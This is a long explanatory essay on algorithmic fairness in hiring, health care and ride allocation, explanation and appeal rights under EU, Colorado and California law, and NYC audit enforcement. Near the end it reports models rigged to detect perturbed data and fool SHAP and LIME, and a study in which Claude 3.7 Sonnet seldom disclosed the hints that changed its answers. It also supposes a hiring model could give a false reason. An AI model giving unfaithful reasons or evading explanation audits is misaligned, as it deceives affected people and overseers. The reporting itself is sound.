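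In the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. One reason is that poorer patients, and patients who distrust doctors, get less treatment for the same illness. The software correctly predicted these lower costs and so gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. If the hospital had selected equally sick people of both races, the Black share of those selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

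A career break can be a proxy for illness in a tool's input data. Here the tool predicted the proxy itself, using cost in place of need. This kind of proxy is harder to notice because the usual tests compare the predictions with the proxy. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the developer could have published an honest audit showing that its score was calibrated for both races. The bias appeared only when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the patients' health.

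The developer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose Optum business sold the software, and told it to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it.

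The developer chose to predict cost, probably because insurers record every bill while nobody records need so neatly. But the hospital chose to use that forecast to decide who needed help. A hospital can defend predicting cost if it wants to reduce its spending, but not if it tells patients the programme is for the sickest people. The hospital could have counted illnesses in its own records and found that the forecast did not match need.

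Other systems also use proxies. The pymetrics score used resemblance to current staff as a proxy for ability. Nursing-home forecasts use the length of past stays as a proxy for need, although an insurer may have cut some of those stays short.

### Testing language models with different names

Researchers who test language models on CVs change the name on a CV and see whether the model's answer changes. They usually can't calculate error rates, because nobody knows which of their invented applicants would do the job well. Fairness in this test means that the same CV gets the same answer whoever sends it. The tool in the example could pass the test perfectly and still have an impact ratio of 0.4, since a tool that never sees names or groups can still select fewer people from group B.

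In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) put 80 names on 554 résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They used three embedding models, which turn texts into vectors, and counted whose résumés were among the 10% most similar to each description. White-associated names had an advantage in 85.1% of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. Black men's names never had an advantage over white men's. These figures measure how often one group had an advantage, not how large it was.

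Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, got nearly the opposite result. They asked 14 language models whether to call back applicants for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back only one applicant in 1,396 pairs, and in 953 of those it chose the white applicant. Its callback rate was therefore 2.12 percentage points higher for white applicants, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap that a large field experiment had found among human employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black ones, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant race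 or gender gap.

Models can still favour men when they estimate salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 2,484 anonymous résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, covering two genders and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Each model estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior personnel expert. The male versions got higher estimates from all five models in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Some of this gap came from adjectives the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns alone, it explained between a third and three fifths of the gap.

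The results don't strictly contradict each other. A model can recommend women for callbacks more often and still predict lower pay for them, so an employer that uses it for both tasks could discriminate against men in callbacks and against women in pay. The difference in methods also matters. Wilson and Caliskan measured the similarity of texts, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no from models, most of which developers had trained to avoid offensive answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that this later training explains the reversal. That is plausible, but they tested only one model from 2023, which is weak evidence for a trend.

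Details of the request can matter as much as the model. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the researchers added realistic details about the employer. The models then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested changes to the job advertisement instead. Across six models, advertisements that stressed assertive qualities lowered the scores of female applicants, and wording that hinted at exclusion lowered those of non-white applicants. However, the models were given an explicit label for each applicant's group, and that label caused most of the effect, so the effect might be much smaller when a name is the only sign of an applicant's group.

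An employer therefore can't rely on somebody else's audit of the same model. The employer chose the model, the instructions and the advertisement, and it can test the combination by changing the names on a few hundred old applications. A developer that supplies all of these as a finished product should do the testing itself. Neither can defend a gap by saying that it favours a group employers used to reject, because US discrimination law also protects white and male applicants.

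### AI and recruiters judging the same interviews

Slightly biased software may still be an improvement if recruiters are more biased. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared software with recruiters in a field experiment led from Monash University. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and asked applicants to record answers to five standard questions. A widely used commercial tool and four professional recruiters scored the same 1,019 interviews from 0 to 5. The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the tool used only the transcripts. Its developer had trained the tool's model on more than 125,000 interviews rated by experts.

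| Share of the group | All those interviewed | Recruiters' top 10% | AI's top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 62.9% | 42.2% |
| Underrepresented minorities (mostly Black and Hispanic) | 32% | 30.0% | 42.0% |

Women's selection rate on the recruiters' shortlist is about 0.84 of men's, which passes the four-fifths rule. On the AI's shortlist, men's rate is only about half of women's, which clearly fails it. The recruiters' shortlist was longer because many of their scores were tied. These ratios don't establish that the AI discriminated against men, though an employer that looked only at them would conclude that it did. Women may have given better answers, or the recruiters may have undervalued them.

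To compare the AI's scores with the recruiters', the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later and found about 80% of them. Applicants whose AI score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. The recruiters' score added almost nothing to the prediction once the AI's score was taken into account. The AI's scores predicted success about equally well for men and women.

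The recruiters also had some familiar weaknesses. If they liked an applicant's first answer, they tended to score the other four similarly. The correlations between their scores were above 0.8, compared with around 0.5 for the AI. The recruiters' scores drifted over the day and became less predictive. Nearly half of their scores fell between 3 and 4, which made it harder to tell applicants apart.

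These results favour the software, but by less than they seem to. The AI's scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job, and the recruiters' scores explained less than 1%. Finding a job is also only a proxy for being good at one. Other employers decided who got those jobs, and the platform that supplies this tool serves more than 60% of the 100 largest US companies, so some applicants may have succeeded because the same software scored them highly elsewhere. A better test of whether the AI overrates women would be to hire men and women with the same score and compare their work.

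The recorded interviews also put applicants off before any scoring. When the researchers asked applicants only to confirm their interest, 85% did so, compared with 68% who attended a live online interview and 40% who completed a recorded one. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording. A tool that rates women highly can't help those who dropped out, and an audit that covers only completed interviews will miss them. The employer chose to require a recording, so it should have to explain that choice as well as the scores.

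### Equal earnings per hour for drivers

Qualifications matter less in ride allocation, because most drivers can do most trips. It also wouldn't make sense to require each trip to be fair, since one driver has to get the short trip and another the long one. *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) proposes that drivers should earn the same per hour over a longer period, such as a month. This means *U*/*T* should be equal for all drivers, where *U* is a driver's earnings and *T* is the time they were active. A driver who gets poor trips on Monday can make up for them by Friday, and one who works twice as long earns twice as much.

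The test used a month of data from a taxi company in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and about 231,000 trips. The company sent each passenger the nearest free driver. Although this rule seems neutral, the lower-earning half of the drivers received only 28% of the income, partly because drivers worked different hours. Work was scarce, and usually only about a fifth of the available drivers had a passenger.

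The researchers then replayed the month with other rules. They measured a driver's earnings as the distance driven with passengers minus the distance driven to reach them, and used the distance driven to reach passengers as a stand-in for waiting time. The table compares four rules with sending the nearest driver.

| Rule | Inequality in hourly earnings | Drivers' total earnings | Distance to passengers |
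|---|---|---|---|
| The driver with the lowest hourly earnings chooses first | −97% | −42% | +194% |
| Equalise hourly earnings only | +444% | −3% | +13% |
| Equalise total earnings only | −7% | +0.3% | −1% |
| Balance hourly earnings against distance | −1% | +1% | −4% |

Letting the lowest earner choose first made drivers' hourly earnings almost equal, but mainly by making drivers poorer. The typical distance to a passenger rose from about 1 km to 3.9 km, and the extra unpaid driving caused nearly all of the drivers' losses. At 25 km an hour, a passenger's wait would rise from about two and a half minutes to nine and a half.

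The second rule was meant to be fair, but it left long-serving drivers with almost no trips. It assigned trips to bring every driver up to the highest hourly earnings anyone had achieved. A driver who did one lucrative trip and went home set a standard that nobody working long hours could reach. Newcomers' averages rise quickly, so the software could get closer to the target by giving trips to them. Sühr and colleagues suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently available.

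The last two rules left passengers and drivers no worse off overall, but they barely reduced inequality. The researchers warn that even this result may be peculiar to their data, in which drivers happened to end up closer to their next passengers. They also assumed that nobody would refuse a trip or cancel after a long wait. Still, the results suggest that a platform could make earnings slightly more equal without making either group worse off overall, but that going much further would make passengers wait longer. With so many idle drivers, admitting fewer of them might raise hourly earnings more than any matching rule, though it would exclude some people from the work.

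The platform decides how to weigh passengers' time against drivers' income, and passengers can leave for a competitor more easily than a full-time driver can. In Europe, a driver can ask for the main criteria used to assign his trips. He may learn that the software always sends the nearest car, but the platform doesn't have to show that this rule is fair to him.

### The gender gap on Uber

A pay formula that ignores who is driving can also produce unequal earnings per hour. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that women earned about 7% less per hour than men, although Uber paid both by the same formula. One of the researchers, Jonathan Hall, worked for Uber.

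Cook and colleagues attribute the whole gap to three causes. Men drove about 2.2% faster, which explained half of it. They also had more experience on the platform, which explained a third, because drivers learn when and where to work. The rest arose because men drove more in places with higher surge prices and shorter waits.

Experience, location and speed explain the pay gap between male and female drivers, but that doesn't show the gap is fair. The part due to experience is the easiest to defend, since a new male driver also earns less than an experienced one. Location is harder to defend, because a woman who avoids certain areas at night for fear of passengers isn't choosing as freely as someone who prefers to work near home. Speed is the most doubtful, because although passengers like to arrive sooner, a platform that in effect pays people to drive faster may be rewarding risk. The platform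 could change the pay formula for all drivers without considering gender.

The data also come from before Uber introduced dynamic pricing, so the gap may now be larger or smaller, and a driver who sees only her own payments can't tell. Uber chose both the old formula and the new one, but a woman who drives as an independent contractor generally can't use Title VII to make the company defend either, because that law protects employees and people applying to become employees.

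## Explanations and appeals

The driver can at least see her own payments, but an applicant who gets a one-line rejection can't tell whether software was involved. To hold anyone accountable, an affected person has to know that the organisation used software and why it gave the result it did. She also needs a way to correct wrong data about her and a reviewer who can change the outcome. These requirements depend on each other, because she won't ask about software she doesn't know was used, and without reasons she can only tell the reviewer that she disagrees.

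### Three explanations for one rejection

Suppose April applies for a job as an accounts manager. The employer's software awards up to 40 points for experience (four for each year), up to 40 for skills (eight for each of the five in the advertisement) and 20 for continuous employment, less 12 for a career break of over a year. Recruiters read only applications with at least 60 points. The software finds five years' experience, three of the five skills and a 14-month break in April's CV, so she gets 20 + 24 + 8 = 52 points. The employer could explain this in three ways:

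| Type of explanation | What the employer could write | What April can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| General account | "Our software scores experience, skills and continuity of employment. Recruiters read applications that score at least 60 out of 100." | Whether these criteria suit the job |
| Main factors | "You scored 52. You lost 20 points for experience, 16 for skills, because we found only three of the five, and 12 for a career break." | Whether the facts are right, and whether a break should count |
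| Counterfactual | "With two more years' experience you would have passed." | Whether she really has only five years |

The general account is the same for every applicant. April can use it to argue that a career break has little to do with accounting, but she can't tell from it whether the break lowered her score. The main factors show her what to check. If she has a fourth skill that her CV describes in words the software didn't recognise, correcting that error brings her score to 60.

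Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, partly because a company can give them without revealing how its model works. They are also easy to understand, but the employer chooses which ones to give. April would also have passed with one more skill (60 points) or without the career break (64). If she hears only about experience, she may spend two years gaining it and never learn that the break counted against her, which could have been her best ground for a discrimination claim. The employer could avoid this by listing every change that would have been enough on its own. Even then, the advice holds only while the threshold stays at 60. If recruiters read the top 500 applications instead, whether two more years would help depends on who else applies.

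### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

In a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, the EU's top court, the CJEU, considered what explanation people can demand for an automated decision. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a woman known as CK because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not telling her enough about the logic involved. The Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling then decided the company had already told her enough. CK appealed, and a Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her and whether trade secrets could limit it.

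The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. It reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The GDPR entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, so that she can state her view and contest the result.
2. She can't do this unless she understands the decision. The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.
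3. A complex formula does not explain this to her, and neither does a detailed description of every step. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.
4. If the company thinks that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two interests. National law can't simply exclude trade secrets from disclosure.

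After this ruling, a company such as SCHUFA can't make the final decision on whether its factors and weights stay secret. It can still withhold its source code from the applicant, and the counterfactual the court suggested would let it withhold most of its weights too. In April's case, a letter about two more years' experience might satisfy the court's suggestion without telling her about the career break, though the letter alone probably wouldn't explain the principles the employer applied.

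The ruling concerns decisions covered by Article 22. If a recruiter with real influence over the decision rejects April, she may not be entitled to this explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 partly fills this gap because it covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the decision. If such a decision significantly affects someone and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For April, those elements should include the career break. The article does not itself give her a right to correct anything or to have someone reconsider the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation.

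The relevant list includes software for recruiting and managing workers, for emergency triage and for pricing health insurance. Diagnostic software generally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, rather than through the list, so the man whose brain bleed went unnoticed probably couldn't use Article 86. It is also doubtful whether an applicant can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, when the Act's postponed rules for high-risk hiring software begin to apply.

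### Colorado's SB 26-189

Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), an employer must tell applicants that it is using automated decision-making software when they encounter it. Within 30 days of a decision against an applicant, the employer must describe the software's role in plain language. The applicant can then request their data, correct factual errors and ask for a human to review the decision. The law firm ZwillGen says the applicant can also ask for the names of the system and its developer, and for the types and sources of data the system used, but that the employer must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

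The developer's name may be the most valuable item for an applicant who wants to bring a case like Mobley's. The description of the software's role may disappoint her, because "The software scored your application and no recruiter read it" is accurate but gives April none of the reasons for the decision. Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on the state's draft rules, argues in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* that a right to review requires more than an invitation to appeal, because people must be able to identify the grounds for the decision.

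The attorney general's draft rules of 6 October would give April somewhat more. Crenshaw (2026) notes in the US Chamber of Commerce's objections, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that applicants could demand their final score or rank, so April would learn that she got 52. She could not demand that the score itself be corrected, because the right to correction excludes opinions, predictions and scores, but she could correct the missing skill and ask the employer to reconsider. Applicants who challenge Eightfold's scores under the older credit-reporting law would face a similar limit.

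The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. A legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI could still delay that date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

SB 26-189 replaces a stricter law from 2024, which never took effect. According to the law firm Finnegan, the legislature dropped a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and reports to the attorney general. The old law would have required April's employer to look for discrimination before anyone complained, while the new one mostly requires it to answer people after it has rejected them. This is cheaper for the employer, but it relies on applicants to notice problems that are hard for them to see.

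Applicants can't sue under the new law, though they can still bring discrimination claims under existing laws. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the new law also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of such software, so an employer can no longer pass that cost to the developer.

Patients and drivers get much less. Holland & Knight describe special arrangements for health-care organisations, insurers and FDA-regulated devices. The Colorado General Assembly's bill *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions*, as introduced, defined "employment" as work that creates or may create an employer–employee relationship, which would leave out a driver who works as a contractor.

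### California's two sets of rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decisions, which start to apply on the same day as Colorado's law, go further on explanations. A business must notify people before it uses software to make a significant decision about them. On request, it must explain the software's logic clearly enough for a person to understand how it processed her data, and must explain how the business used the output. This comes close to a right to be told the main factors. But if a recruiter properly considers April's score alongside her CV, these rules don't apply to the decision.

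The regulations also let people opt out of automated decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. An employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal for hiring decisions if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and if the software works as intended without unlawful discrimination. A rejected applicant may want to dispute whether the software meets that second condition.

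Governor Gavin Newsom signed a separate law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

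If an employer relies "primarily" on software to dismiss an employee, a person must first corroborate the result using the underlying data or other relevant information. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that the employer can't use a result that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate. The employer must also tell employees that it relied primarily on software and whom to contact, and describe the data about them on request. Because the review happens automatically before the dismissal, it also protects employees who would never appeal.

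Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. Fisher Phillips, a law firm for employers, reports that he objected to requiring notices for even "the most innocuous tools", such as scheduling software. Legislators also narrowed the new bill. According to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), earlier versions protected "workers" and covered deactivation, gave workers a copy of 12 months of their data, and let them sue. The final version protects only employees, gives them a description of their data, and leaves enforcement to the state's labour commissioner and public prosecutors, with a $500 civil penalty per violation. It therefore does not protect drivers whom California treats as contractors. The privacy regulations, which cover independent contractors as well as employees, may help them more.

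| | EU (GDPR, solely automated decisions) | Colorado | California privacy rules | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Yes | Before use, and within 30 days of an adverse decision | Before use | With the decision |
| Reason | Procedure and principles actually applied | The software's role | The logic and how the business used the output | Description of the employee's data |
| Correction | Personal data | Factual data, not scores | Personal data | No use of output that the reviewer finds inaccurate |
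| Human review | On request | On request, if commercially reasonable | Appeal or opt-out, with an exception for hiring | Before the decision, if the employer relies primarily on software |

### Reasons that don't match the software

April's 52 points are easy to explain because the score is a sum. Suppose the software instead rejected everyone who had both a career break and less than six years' experience. April has both, and would have passed if she had only one. SHAP, a popular method for dividing a result among its causes, averages each factor's effect over every order in which one could add the factors. Here it attributes half of the rejection to each factor. That is a reasonable convention, but April might conclude that she needed to fix both, when fixing either would have been enough.

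Explanations can also be wrong. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that decided by race alone, and showed that SHAP and a similar method, LIME, often attributed the results to harmless factors. Both methods test a model on altered versions of real data, and the rigged models detected the altered data and treated it differently. Few employers would rig a model this way to deceive applicants, but a regulator shouldn't accept a SHAP or LIME explanation as proof that a model ignores race.

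A language model may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its answer. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. A hiring model could likewise mark April down because of her name and write that she lacks leadership experience. Human managers also give false reasons. Herbert rejected April because she is a Black woman, but he is unlikely to have admitted that in a letter. An employer can test the software's reason by adding leadership experience to the CV and running the software again, but can't repeat Herbert's decision in the same way.

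The CJEU requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which rules out giving a plausible but false reason. But applicants may find the false reason just as convincing as the true one.

### Cost and gaming

Deployers object that all this is expensive. Crenshaw complains that Colorado has published no estimate of the cost, and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. Technology and banking groups also called for more time at a hearing in October, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The request for more time is fair, because the rules may become final only weeks before they apply. The attorney general has promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the promise isn't binding.

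Human review need not take an unmanageable amount of time. Suppose an employer rejects 9,900 of 10,000 applicants and 12% of them ask for a review, the same rate as for refusals in Medicare Advantage. At four minutes each, the reviews would take about two working weeks. Careful reviews of 20 minutes each would take about ten weeks, still less than the 17 weeks needed to spend four minutes reading every application.

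The draft rules would also make employers name each source of personal data, including their suppliers' own sources. Crenshaw wants them to disclose only categories, such as "public records". That wouldn't help April much if a data broker had recorded the wrong degree, because she would not know whom to ask for a correction. As a fallback, Crenshaw suggests naming only the source that supplied the data directly. This seems a sensible compromise if that source has to tell April where it got the data.

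The other main objection is that people will game the system. Crenshaw warns that disclosed scores could let someone reverse-engineer a model. If April's employer disclosed only total scores, four applicants with suitably different CVs could compare scores and work out the points for a year, a skill and a break. A model with hundreds of inputs would take far more applicants, but the 258 British drivers who pooled their records helped researchers predict Uber's pay quite accurately.

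The risk that people will game a system once its criteria are disclosed depends on what they can do with the knowledge. An applicant who learns that a skill counts and then acquires it isn't gaming the system, and an interviewer can check whether an applicant is lying about having it. If adding a keyword is enough to pass, the test is poor whether or not the employer discloses the score. Disclosure is riskier in fraud detection, because a cheat who knows the exact limit on cancellation fees can stay just below it, but a platform can still tell a driver which trips looked suspicious without revealing the limit.

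A lawyer for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), by contrast, testified that many of Colorado's draft rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

### People who never appeal

Few Medicare Advantage refusals are appealed, although most appeals succeed, and rejected job applicants have even less reason to try. In Colorado the explanation may arrive a month after the rejection, when someone else may have the job. An employer therefore can't assume that applicants who don't appeal accept the decision. When an appeal does reveal a mistake, the employer can check whether it affected other applicants. If a reviewer finds that the software missed a skill because April described it in different words, the employer can search the other rejected CVs for those words and rescore the ones that contain them.

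Some problems won't appear in any appeal. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at April's employer, and the software deducts 12 points for a career break from 100 of the men and 300 of the women. Even if all 400 received a complete and accurate explanation, April would learn that she lost 12 points for the break, but not that three quarters of the people who lost those points were women. If she won her appeal because of the missing skill, the employer could invite her to an interview without looking at the deduction.

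## Audits, records and enforcement

Somebody has to compare all 2,000 applications to April's employer to discover that the career-break deduction falls mostly on women. April can't do this because she has only her own letter. An audit serves this purpose by systematically checking how a system treats people across many decisions.

### What an auditor needs

An auditor who had only a list of applicants and results could see that the employer rejected more women than men, but not why. If the employer had also logged each applicant's inputs and score, the auditor could add the 12 points back for the 400 people with a career break and count how many would have reached the threshold of 60. If 60 women and 20 men would have reached it, then those 80 people missed the threshold only because of the deduction.

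She also needs to know what the recruiters did next. If they overrode the software's rejection of 10 of the 60 women and 10 of the 20 men, women's share of those rejected rose from 75% to about 83%. She can see this only if the employer stores the software's output separately from the final decision. The employer should also record which version of the software and which threshold it used each day, because otherwise a change in March could hide a problem in February.

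An auditor can make these comparisons only if they know which applicants are women. Employers have good reason to avoid holding data on ethnicity or disability, which can leak, and many applicants prefer not to supply it. But nobody can measure a disparity between groups without data on who belongs to each group. The plaintiffs suing Workday had this problem when the records they obtained left out applicants' ages.

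Records of outcomes are the hardest to get because they exist only for the people the employer hired, and even those records can mislead. Recruiters may hire a few low scorers who interviewed very well. If these people do as well in the job as the high scorers, the score will look useless, although it might predict performance well among ordinary applicants. Hiring some low scorers at random would be a fairer test, but few employers would agree to it.

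### What a Local Law 144 audit measures

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required any employer that screens applicants with covered software to have an independent auditor test it every year, to publish a summary of the results and to tell applicants about the software. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the country.

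The audit reports impact ratios by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. It need not cover age or disability, so it could miss much of what Mobley alleges. The law also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software, although a rejected applicant's lawyer might find the figure useful. Illinois has gone further in this respect, as its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

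Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. They explain that auditors compare selection rates when software selects applicants, but when it scores them, auditors compare the share of each group scoring above the median. Employers rarely use the median as their threshold. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 55 men and 45 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

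An employer can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, because the law lets an auditor pool results from several employers that use the same software. If there are too few real results, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16% of the audit reports did so, and at least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results didn't reflect how the software treats applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

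In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with an earlier study's finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report in that study contained about 30 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 70% of such reports would contain at least one that did. Some low ratios are therefore probably chance results for small groups, and an auditor should check the underlying numbers before suspecting the software.

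Missing group data are a bigger problem, and 83% of the audits had some. Suppose the software selects 250 of 500 men and 225 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 200 applicants did not state their sex. Let *s* be the number of women known to have been selected, *n* the number of women known to have applied, and *x* the number of applicants of unknown sex. If all of the unknowns were women, the women's selection rate would lie between

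*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*),

or between 32% and 61%. Compared with the men's 50%, that gives an impact ratio anywhere from 0.64 to 1.21. When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing people are unlikely all to belong to one group. On the milder assumption that they resemble the other applicants, the figure was 28%, which is still a good reason to distrust an employer or developer that calls its software unbiased because of such an audit.

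### Who decides whether the law applies

In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that, of 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered".

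An employer that gives a score the same weight as each of two other criteria may honestly conclude that the law doesn't apply. But an employer whose auditor finds a low ratio has a strong incentive to reach the same conclusion and publish nothing, so the published audits probably make hiring software look better than it is.

Even published audits can be hard to find. The city kept no public collection of them, and some employers replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues looked for 2024 successors to 25 audit reports from 2023 and found them for only 13.

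### How New York City enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of its first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the reviewers' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out audits under the law.)

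The department examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including some with auditors' independence and methods. The department had not used its own investigation workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department's choice of companies was a more basic weakness. University researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the department chose from those lists, so it would have missed any employer that had ignored the law completely. It relied on complaints to find such employers, but many applicants don't know that software scored them.

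The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted one. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. These two steps would probably have helped applicants most.

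The department has since gained more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under him. In September 2026 the city won $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that a new data research division helped.

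The same analysts could presumably spot an audit based on random scores. But investigators in a wage case can compare what a company paid with what it owed, whereas Local Law 144 sets no ratio that an employer has to reach. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can compare their software's warnings with what later happened to patients, so they should be able to audit it better than employers can audit theirs. The best-known example is a sepsis prediction model released in 2018 by Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital.

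According to a summary by NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung research institute, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%), even though it raised alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations. These figures imply that only about one alert in eight concerned a patient with sepsis.

The model had performed much better in Epic's own tests. Epic's fact sheet reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.63 in Michigan, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the illness gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. One likely reason for the difference is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis, so a prediction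 could count as correct even when the doctor had already noticed the illness. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version beat the first at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, and this time Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were realistic. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 health-care organisations still used the old one.

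The results also show why a hospital can't rely on another hospital's audit. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the Michigan hospital had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. The Michigan hospital would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of patients who triggered an alert had sepsis, depending on the health system.

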